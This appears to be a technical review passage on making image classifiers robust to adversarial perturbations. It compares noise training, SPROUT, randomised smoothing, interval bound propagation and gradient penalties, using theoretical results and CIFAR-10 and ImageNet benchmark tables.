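One part of the relation holds for any boundary shape. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, a flat boundary gives the largest median distance to an error. No training method can therefore protect noisy images from small changes without also making errors in noise rare.

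The theorem concerns distances from noisy images, though, and a clean image can be better protected. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, withstands changes of up to 0.3 per pixel by comparing pixels with thresholds. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, however, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. That noise changes about a third of the pixels by more than 0.3, which pushes many of them across the thresholds. Ford and colleagues attribute this exception to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

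They also tested several ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues had shown to rely on gradient masking, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None made the classifier more robust to Gaussian noise. Testing in noise requires no gradients, so it can quickly check a claimed defence. However, the MNIST network would have failed this check despite being robust within its budget.

### Stability training

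Noise becomes more useful with the penalty from stability training, which Zheng and colleagues had left out to save computation. The loss then has the form

L(x, y) + λ · D( f(x), f(x + δ) )

D measures the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and noisy images, and λ sets the weight of D. If D is the squared difference between raw scores, its average for small noise is s² times the sum of the squared score gradients. Unlike the curvature penalty, this average does not shrink as the network becomes confident. For the classifier with weights of 0.1 and a margin of 5, the average is 0.01, about 300 times the increase in loss from noise alone.

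The noise-only version of Addepalli and colleagues' method used a penalty of this kind and kept about 32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. Cheng and colleagues' noise-trained network had no such penalty and kept less than 10%, although it also used a different architecture and different noise. The penalty still measures an average over random directions. It adds up squared gradients, while the effect of an ℓ∞ attack depends on the sum of their absolute values, so many small gradients can add little to the penalty but make the attack much stronger.

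### SPROUT: noise, mixed images and adjusted labels

Cheng and colleagues used their noise-trained network as a baseline for a fuller method called SPROUT, which also computes no attacks on images. It combines three changes to the training data:

- It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each image.
- It blends pairs of images, and their labels, in the same random proportions. This technique is known as mixup.
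- It softens the labels, so that a picture of a cat might count as 99% cat and 1% other classes. The extra weight follows a distribution whose parameters β the algorithm adjusts during training.

The label adjustment uses an idea from adversarial training. At each step, the algorithm changes the network's weights to lower the loss and changes β to raise it, so it searches for the hardest labels rather than the hardest pixels. All the images share one set of parameters, which takes one extra backward pass to update.

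SPROUT's reported results are far better than those of PGD training. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet trained with SPROUT had 90.56% clean accuracy and 64.32% under 100-step PGD with ten restarts, at a perturbation budget of 0.03. The PGD-trained network scored 87.25% and 44.98% and took about five times as long to train. Cheng and colleagues also tested each component of SPROUT separately on a smaller network, VGG-16.

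| Training method (CIFAR-10, VGG-16) | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed images | 0.76% | 0.08% |
| Gaussian noise | 12.44% | 9.46% |
| Adjusted labels | 29.64% | 9.77% |
| Mixed images and adjusted labels | 17.53% | 7.97% |
| Noise and mixed images | 41.88% | 40.29% |
| Noise and adjusted labels | 55.27% | 53.79% |
| All three (SPROUT) | 62.64% | 58.93% |
| PGD adversarial training | 36.63% | 36.29% |

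Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the adjusted labels. Under 100-step PGD, however, accuracy fell below 10% for every combination without noise. They also describe SPROUT's accuracy as close to the sum of its ingredients' separate accuracies, but under this attack that sum is only about 19%.

The adjusted labels are also a reason for doubt. Used alone, they lost two thirds of their apparent robustness when the attack went from 20 to 100 steps, which suggests that they slow the attack more than they stop it. Soft labels train the network to keep its scores closer together, which flattens the loss. Cheng and colleagues present SPROUT's flatter loss surface as strong evidence of robustness, but dividing all of a network's scores by ten would also flatten the loss without changing any decision boundary.

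SPROUT's other tests don't settle whether it is robust. It kept 89.1% accuracy on examples made to fool an ordinary network, but that kind of attack barely hurt Mądry and colleagues' network either. Its 85.21% under the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack was measured at a budget of 0.05, a tenth of the usual one. On ImageNet, it kept 35.04% at a budget of 0.015, but the attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. Testing with AutoAttack would be much more informative, since it includes attacks that are unaffected by rescaling the network's scores. Until SPROUT passes that test, its 64% is weak evidence that noise with softer labels can replace adversarial training.

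### Why ordinary training settles on fragile networks

Many different networks can classify the same training images correctly, with or without noise, and some may be far more robust than others. Theorists have investigated which of these networks gradient descent finds. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. They considered m training points in d dimensions, each of length √d and nearly orthogonal to the others.

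A robust network exists for such data, with one neuron for each training point that stays inactive on all the other points. Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, instead ends at a network that a single vector can fool. Adding this vector to the points of one class and subtracting it from those of the other flips the network's prediction for every training point. The vector's length is of the order of √(d/m), where d is the input dimension and m is the number of training points, so it gets shorter as m grows.

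A linear classifier shows where the weakness comes from. Take 1,000 points exactly at right angles in 3,072 dimensions, with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, and use the weights

w = (1/d) · Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

The classifier gives every point a score equal to its label, so it makes no mistakes. But w has a component along all 1,000 points, so an attacker can use all of those components at once to shift the score. A change of length √(3,072/1,000), or about 1.75, reaches the boundary. The network with one neuron per point withstands any change up to length 13.9.

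The training favours small weights. Earlier theorems showed that once such a network classifies all its training points correctly, gradient flow moves towards a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights while keeping every point's margin at 1 or more. If the 1,000 points are split evenly between two classes, two neurons that average over the classes can meet this constraint with less than a twentieth of the squared weight that 1,000 separate neurons need. The margin in this problem is a difference in scores, and maximising it relative to the weights does not maximise the distance to the decision boundary in image space.

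Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result from training points to test points. Their data come from k clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles, and each example is a centre plus Gaussian noise. The trained network classifies new examples almost perfectly, but a change of order √(d/k) flips nearly all of its predictions. A robust network would withstand changes of order √d. The harmful change depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so it works on every network training could produce. This may help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

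In this setting, the noise vector in each example can be about as long as the cluster centre, so the network in effect trains on very noisy copies of k clean patterns. It still ends up fragile, because a score that averages over the clusters also averages out the noise.

However, real images are far from meeting the assumptions in these proofs. With noise that strong, the conditions of Frei and colleagues require more than a million dimensions even for two clusters, but CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072. The proofs also cover only two-layer networks and input changes measured by ℓ2 distance.

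*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) replaced gradient flow with ordinary gradient descent over a finite number of steps and proved that each neuron's weights approach an average of the cluster centres. The proof needs other strong assumptions, including that the number of dimensions is at least of the order of k¹⁰. The paper also proved that the same kind of training finds a robust network if each training example is labelled with its cluster instead of only its class.

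To test this on images, Li and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups. A network trained on the ten original labels told the groups apart more robustly than one trained on the merged labels. But more detailed labels can only be part of the answer, since the accuracy of ordinary networks trained on all ten labels still falls to about 0% under PGD at the usual perturbation budget.

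A different activation function might also change what the training finds. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) raised the ReLU's output to a power and rescaled it to match, so that a neuron responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights. For 100 clusters with centres of length 1, the averaging classifier can fail when an input moves by about 0.1, while a classifier with separate neurons for each cluster withstands moves of up to about 0.71. They proved these distances for classifiers they had built by hand. They conjecture that gradient flow would find the robust one, and their experiments support this.

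Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, which makes networks vulnerable in another way. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi showed that networks trained on data in a low-dimensional subspace are fragile to changes perpendicular to it, as *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023) recounts. Each update to the first layer's weights is a combination of training images, so the weights keep their random starting values in directions perpendicular to all the training images. Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large ones, makes the network more robust to changes in those directions. Noisy images extend into those directions, which may be one reason noise training helps at all.

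Training for longer is not a promising remedy either. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) analysed a network with two neurons and two training points, at −1 and +1, for which the most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but for almost every starting point the distance left after t steps shrinks only like 1/ln(t). Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster, though their proof covers only this two-neuron network. On the clustered data that Frei and colleagues studied, even unlimited training would produce a fragile network.

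## Can training on noisy images give a provable guarantee?

A network trained on noisy images can give a provable guarantee if it also classifies each test image by a majority vote over many noisy copies, a method called randomised smoothing. Two earlier groups had proved weaker guarantees, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) was the first to prove the largest guarantee that the votes alone can support. The guarantee covers ℓ2 changes and holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no test with PGD or AutoAttack can show.

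### A vote over noisy copies

Training is ordinary noise training, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The difference comes at test time, when the smoothed classifier g returns the label that the network f gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + δ) = c ), where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote cannot change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

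R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Here Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose σ is 0.5, and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. The theorem holds for any network, whatever its architecture or size.

Without the vote, the same network has no such guarantee, because it can still fail on a single image very close to the original. Such an error doesn't change the vote if the region where the network fails fills only a small share of the surrounding space.

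The vote doesn't work well without noise training either, because the network has learned to classify only clean images, not heavily noisy ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for a related method that uses Laplace noise and certifies changes by their ℓ1 norm. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy (the share of test images that the classifier provably gets right under every permitted change) was 12.8% with ordinary training, close to the 10% that guessing would give, and 60.4% with noise training.

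### Why the radius holds

With two classes, the proof is simple and geometric. An attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The defender knows only that the network labels 90% of the original cloud "cat". The remaining 10% could lie anywhere, so the defender has to assume the most harmful arrangement.

The shift makes points far out in the direction of δ more common and points on the opposite side less common. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical theorem from 1933, implies that errors therefore do the most harm when they all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. If 10% of the cloud lies beyond this boundary, the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.64 from the image. If the attacker moves the image exactly that far, the centre of the cloud is on the boundary and the vote is tied. Any shorter move leaves "cat" in the majority.

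Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to a network's nearest error, but they had to assume that the boundary was flat. Randomised smoothing does not need this assumption because a flat boundary is its worst case.

The worst case also shows that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R. For any change longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares switches its answer. By comparison, the inequality that Zhang and Liang used for randomised discretisation would give a radius of 0.40 for the cat image, and could never give more than σ, however one-sided the vote.

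### Results and costs

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at several noise levels. The table shows the best noise level for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

At the time, no other certified defence had been shown to work on full-size ImageNet pictures. However, the certified radii are small. A change of length 1.0 could alter 1,000 of an image's about 150,000 pixel values by 8 grey levels each. Certifying larger radii takes more noise, which lowers clean accuracy by hiding detail that the network needs.

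Smoothing also needs many forward passes at test time. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its probability. This procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. They took pB to be at most 1 − pA. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, so they certified only 500 ImageNet images. At that speed, all 50,000 validation images would have taken about two months on one graphics card.

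Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, a small fraction of other copies might not, so the lower limit on pA stays just below 1. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, so a classifier smoothed with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of zero at a radius of 1.0, however good its network is.

Predicting a label without certifying it takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies of each image, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force the classifier to abstain, without producing a wrong label, by making the vote nearly even.

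### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

Most of the evidence about PGD training concerns ℓ∞ attacks. Changing each of d pixel values by ε produces a change of ℓ2 length ε√d, so dividing the radius of an ℓ2 certificate by √d gives an ℓ∞ certificate. For a CIFAR-10 image, √3,072 is about 55, so the cat image's radius of 0.64 becomes 0.0116, or about 3/255. The usual budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, certifying that radius requires the network to mislabel no more than about one noisy copy in 4,000.

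Dividing by √d may look wasteful, and researchers hoped that some other kind of noise would do better. Three papers from February 2020 showed that it would not help much. The shortest argument comes from Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. They consider a classifier that adds up all the pixel values and answers "dog" if the sum has risen by more than a threshold s. The noise on the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. If 10% of noisy copies are to cross the threshold, s must be about 1.28σ√d. An attacker who raises every pixel by ε moves the sum by εd, and the vote flips once

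ε = 1.28 · σ/√d

For CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5, this is again 3/255. So there is a classifier that produces the same vote shares as in the cat image example and fails exactly where the converted certificate ends. Changing the noise on each pixel cannot remove the factor of √d, because the sum of many independent draws behaves much like a Gaussian whatever noise the defender chose.

The other two papers covered noise that isn't independent from pixel to pixel. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that to guarantee a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible network, the variance of the noise on nearly every pixel must grow in proportion to the number of pixels. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) reached the same 1/√d limit even for noise that varies from image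 to image. Gaussian noise is the best choice for ℓ∞, up to a constant factor.

On ImageNet, the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 6.1 for a 224-by-224-pixel image. Certifying this budget with 90% of the votes would require noise with a standard deviation of 4.75, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can also tolerate more noise, since neighbouring pixels are similar and a network can average over them. Doubling an image's height and width doubles √d, but averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can double as well. On this argument, the ℓ∞ radius stays about the same at higher resolutions instead of shrinking, but 3/255 is already too small.

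All these theorems limit what can be proved from the vote shares. A smoothed network may be much more robust than its certificate indicates, since real networks don't simply add up pixels. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the network than the vote shares, but the one such method they discuss was about 100 times slower. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead smooths the image in lower-dimensional spaces, and its guarantee covers only ℓ2 changes.

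Yang and colleagues had more success with ℓ1 changes, where the budget limits the sum of the pixel changes. They showed that noise drawn uniformly from a cube suits this norm better than Gaussian or Laplace noise. Adding stability training raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ1 radius of 4 from 25% to 39%, again without any adversarial examples.

### Attacking the vote during training

Smoothing needs no adversarial examples, but it may still benefit from them. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, trained the network on images that PGD had altered to fool the vote. Their method, SmoothAdv, draws m noise samples for each image and searches within an ℓ2 budget for the altered image x′ that maximises

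−log( (1/m) · Σ F(x′ + δᵢ) )

F is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and δᵢ is the i-th noise sample. The network then trains on noisy copies of x′.

The order of the average and the logarithm matters. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack that took the logarithm first and then averaged, and it worked poorly. Suppose one change to an image gives the correct label probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.0001 on three noisy copies, while another gives it 0.4 on all three. With two classes, the first change causes one copy to be misclassified and the second causes all three, so only the second changes the majority vote. Averaging the logarithms gives losses of 3.08 and 0.92, so the attack selects the first change, because one very low probability dominates the average. Salman and colleagues' formula averages the probabilities first and gives losses of 0.42 and 0.92, so the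 change that flips the vote has the higher loss.

SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%. On CIFAR-10, the gains were larger:

| ℓ2 radius (CIFAR-10) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noise | 61% | 43% | 22% | 10% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 38% | 24% |
| SmoothAdv with pre-training and unlabelled images | 81% | 63% | 37% | 25% |

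The certification method was the same throughout, so the improvement comes from the networks. SmoothAdv's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than the accuracy that Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained networks kept when Salman and colleagues attacked them. The noise-trained networks were therefore less robust, and a better proof could not have raised their certified accuracy to SmoothAdv's level.

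PGD training that attacked the network alone, without the vote, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv. The attack has to match the classifier people will use, but it doesn't need many steps. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used one noise sample per image and one or two attack steps. On CIFAR-10, they tried up to eight samples and ten steps, which takes far more computation than PGD training on single images.

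Zhai and colleagues soon obtained similar gains without an attack. Their method, MACER (2020), adds a training term that directly increases the certified radius. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) compiles results for both methods. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, MACER reached 59% certified accuracy, against 57.6% for SmoothAdv without extra data. On ImageNet, MACER was one percentage point ahead at 0.5 but six points behind at 3.0. Adversarial examples therefore helped most at large radii, while MACER's training term worked as well at small ones.

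### Removing the noise first

Carlini and colleagues went further and used no robust training. They put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier to clean each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. The guarantee still holds because the smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the network, so the denoiser and classifier together can be treated as a single network.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) had introduced this design with denoisers trained for the purpose, but certified only 33% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Such models train on images of the form

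xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where α falls as the step number t rises. To match smoothing noise of size σ, one picks the step at which (1 − α)/α = σ² and multiplies the noisy image by √α. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in one pass.

The usual many-step process makes sharper images than a single pass but worked less well. It adds random noise at each step and can add details that belong to a different class. A newer sampler that adds no random noise did better than the single pass, but it needed 35 passes through the diffusion model per image.

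| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noise | 43.0% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 12.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 57.6% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 20.0% |
| MACER | 59.0% | 38.0% | 57.0% | 14.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser and ordinary classifier | 63.0% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 13.1% |

The ImageNet result at a radius of 0.5 was 14 points above the previous record, and clean accuracy was 82.8%. At larger radii, adversarially trained smoothing did better. The denoiser's input is then almost all noise, and it tends to fill in content from the wrong class.

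The comparison also favours the newer method because its ImageNet system had about 860 million weights and its classifier had learned from more data than the older networks. A fairer test on CIFAR-10 used a denoiser and a Wide ResNet trained only on that dataset. Together they certified 55.7% at a radius of 0.5, slightly less than SmoothAdv. Training the classifier a little longer on denoised images raised this to 63.8%, still without adversarial examples.

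Each noisy copy now has to pass through two large networks. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second on a data-centre graphics card, so certifying an image with 100,000 copies took about two minutes. Certifying the full test set would take two weeks on one card.

A recent paper, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replaces much of the sampling with a calculation to reduce the computation required. The method approximates the network near each image by a linear function, works out how Gaussian noise spreads through that function, and fits a probability distribution to the outputs. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and nearly ten times faster certification. The original theorem needed no assumptions about the network, but the strength of the new guarantee depends on how well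 the method accounts for errors in the linear approximation.

Raising the noise level σ can increase certified accuracy at large radii but reduce it at small ones. In Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet tests, σ = 0.25 gave 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 0% at 1.0, while σ = 1.0 gave 50.0% and 42.0%. Judging by its subtitle, *Dual Randomized Smoothing: Beyond Global Noise Variance* (2025) looks for an alternative to using one noise level for all images.

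### Bounds instead of votes

Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies robustness to ℓ∞ changes directly, without random noise. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget and calculates the range each unit in the network can take, layer by layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent leading certified training methods.

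Let μ hold the midpoints of the ranges entering a layer and r their half-widths. For a layer that multiplies its input by the weights W and adds b, the new values are

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit never decreases as its input rises, so it is enough to apply it to both ends of the range. At the last layer, the calculation gives a lower limit on the difference between the correct class's score and every other score. If all these limits are positive, no permitted change can cause an error. If not, they still give an upper bound on the worst loss, and the network can train to reduce that bound. This takes only about twice the computation of ordinary training, since each unit has two values instead of one.

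For a linear classifier, the bound is exact and equals the ε‖w‖₁ formula. In a deep network it can be very loose, because IBP treats the units in a layer as if they could vary independently. Suppose two units both copy an input that lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −2 to 2. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

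A network must give up much of its flexibility to keep these exaggerated bounds small. In Salman and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, an IBP network had 50.0% certified accuracy and 70.2% clean accuracy. SmoothAdv, with its certified radius divided by √d, had 68.2% certified accuracy and 86.2% clean accuracy, though its certificates hold only with high probability.

PGD finds only one harmful change, so it gives a lower bound on the worst loss, while interval bounds give an upper bound. A network trained only with PGD may be robust, but its interval bounds are usually too loose to prove it. Training on bounds alone restricts the network too much, so several later methods, such as SABR and MTL-IBP, brought adversarial examples back into certified training and combined them with bounds. The combined loss no longer proves robustness, so the finished network still needs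 separate certification.

### Certified and measured accuracy at 8/255

The smoothing results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 also cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, since any perturbation within that budget has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74.

| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Accuracy | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, trained on noise | 10% | Proof with high probability |
| SmoothAdv with extra data | 25% | Proof with high probability |
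| Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 73.71% | AutoAttack |

The last figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy and the others are lower bounds, so part of the gap may come from proofs that underestimate robustness. The smoothing bound is especially conservative here because converting its certificates to ℓ∞ divides the certified radius by √d. The smoothing results also date from 2019, five years before the adversarially trained network.

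## Can a penalty on gradients replace the attack?

A gradient penalty can bring a network much closer to the robustness of PGD training than random noise alone does, and it needs no adversarial examples. Unlike randomised smoothing, it comes with no proof. The trainer adds a term to the ordinary loss that measures how steeply the loss changes with the pixels of a natural image:

L(x) + λ‖∇ₓL(x)‖

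The weight λ sets how strongly training penalises a steep loss. Drucker and LeCun proposed the gradient penalty in 1991 to help networks generalise, before research on adversarial examples began. Zheng and colleagues' soft-quantisation objective had the same form, but they relied on a layer to make the gradient small.

### The link to one-step attacks

The right norm for the penalty depends on the attack. A step of size ε along the gradient's sign raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, so a defence against ℓ∞ attacks should penalise the ℓ1 norm. For ℓ2 attacks, the matching penalty is the ℓ2 norm. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, used this to show that the penalty is closely related to training with FGSM. If half of the training loss comes from clean images and half from their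 FGSM versions, then

½L(x) + ½L(x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2)‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

To first order, this kind of training is the same as an ℓ1 penalty with weight ε/2.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also proved that, before training, the penalised quantity is larger for larger images. With the usual random starting weights, the slope at each of d pixel values is typically of order 1/√d, so their sum grows like √d. A 224-by-224 ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same ε would raise the loss about seven times as much. They found that this dependence on image size persists after training but weakens as the penalty gets stronger. Gradient sizes also differed greatly between training and test images, so a small penalty on the training set does not guarantee a flat loss on other images.

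### Where the approximation fails

The penalty depends only on the slope of the loss at the original image, so it is a poor estimate of an attack's effect when the loss is curved or ε is large.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how much curvature matters for ℓ2 changes. Let c be the rise in loss that causes an error, g the gradient and ν the greatest curvature in any direction. If the loss is quadratic near the image, the nearest error is at least this far away:

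r = (‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

The distance to the nearest error is exactly r when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. Suppose c is 0.6 and ‖g‖ is 0.1. If the loss were linear, the nearest error would be at a distance of 6, but with a curvature of ν = 10, r is only 0.34. Halving the gradient would double the distance for the linear loss but leave it at about 0.34 for the curved one, so a penalty on the gradient alone would achieve almost nothing here.

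### Double backpropagation and a shortcut

Training on the penalty requires computing how the gradient changes with the weights. In double backpropagation, the software computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, records that computation, and then differentiates through it with respect to the weights.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, considered it impractical for large networks and estimated the slope from two values of the loss instead:

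‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂² ≈ ( (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h )²

Here d is a vector of length 1 along the gradient, and h is a small step. One ordinary backward pass finds d. A second ordinary pass, with d held fixed, gives the gradient with respect to the weights. On CIFAR-10 networks, this method was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

For the ℓ1 penalty, d is the gradient's sign divided by √n, where n is the number of pixel values. This makes x + hd an FGSM image with a tiny step. Finlay and Oberman used h = 0.01, which on CIFAR-10 changes each pixel value by about a twentieth of a grey level. The shortcut therefore uses altered images, but only to measure the slope.

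The gradient penalty was tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with four attacks, including one that uses no gradients. Only the most successful attack on each image was counted.

| Training method (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 hours |
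| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| 7-step PGD training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| 7-step PGD training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

Finlay and Oberman report that their best gradient-penalized networks are about 5 points behind adversarial training in accuracy under attack. For perturbations of 8/255, that gap holds only against the network adversarially trained on smaller perturbations. The network adversarially trained at 8/255 is almost 13 points ahead of theirs, although it loses more clean accuracy.

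They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. The stronger penalty raised top-5 accuracy at 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2%, but accuracy at 8/255 was only 4.1%. This penalty used the ℓ2 norm and did better against ℓ2 attacks, raising the average distance to the nearest error from 0.55 to 1.75. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison because training one would have taken too long. These runs showed that training with the penalty was practical on ImageNet, but not that it could match PGD training there.

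### Making the loss straighter

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that fine-tuning a network on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature of its loss. To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they trained networks for low curvature directly. Their method, CURE, penalises the change in the gradient over a short step:

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

The vector z has length 1 and points along the gradient's sign. If the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal and the penalty is zero. The penalty uses only this direction because checking every direction would take far too many passes, and the gradient tends to point where the curvature is greatest. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random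 directions.

CURE trains a network without searching for adversarial examples. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE, a Wide ResNet kept 41.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network. A 100-step attack lowered the CURE network's accuracy only slightly, to 41.1%, and its accuracy under a gradient-free attack was 44.5%. These results support the view that low curvature contributes to robustness, though it may not account for all of it.

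Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the largest departure from a straight line anywhere within the budget:

γ = max over δ in S: | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x) |

A linear loss is enough to limit an attack because the loss cannot fall below zero. If a change δ raises a linear loss, the opposite change lowers it by the same amount, so δ cannot more than double the loss. A confident network, whose loss is already close to zero, must therefore have a nearly flat loss. If the loss departs from linear by up to γ, the worst loss within the budget is at most 2L(x) + 2γ. With L(x) = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the worst loss is 0.3, so the correct class still has a probability of at least 74%.

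Computing γ requires an inner search like PGD's, but two steps were enough on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues also added a penalty on the slope in the direction the search found. Under attacks with a budget of 4/255, their ResNet-152 had 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for a network trained on 30-step PGD. Their network also had higher clean accuracy (72.7% compared with 69.2%) and trained in 7 hours instead of 36, on 128 of Google's AI chips.

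On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues used a stronger attack that tries every wrong class in turn. Under this attack, local linearisation kept 52.81% accuracy, compared with 50.53% for TRADES and 49.79% for PGD training. A published CURE network fell to 37.57%, although a version that Qin and colleagues retrained kept about 45%. They considered the attack too slow for ImageNet's thousand classes and tested only 1,000 images there, so local linearisation's lead on ImageNet is less certain.

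Local linearisation therefore reduces the number of search steps needed in training but still requires some. A CIFAR-10 network trained with two search steps and only the γ penalty kept 44.5% accuracy under attack, while ordinary adversarial training with two steps ended at 0%.

### A robust ImageNet network trained on natural images

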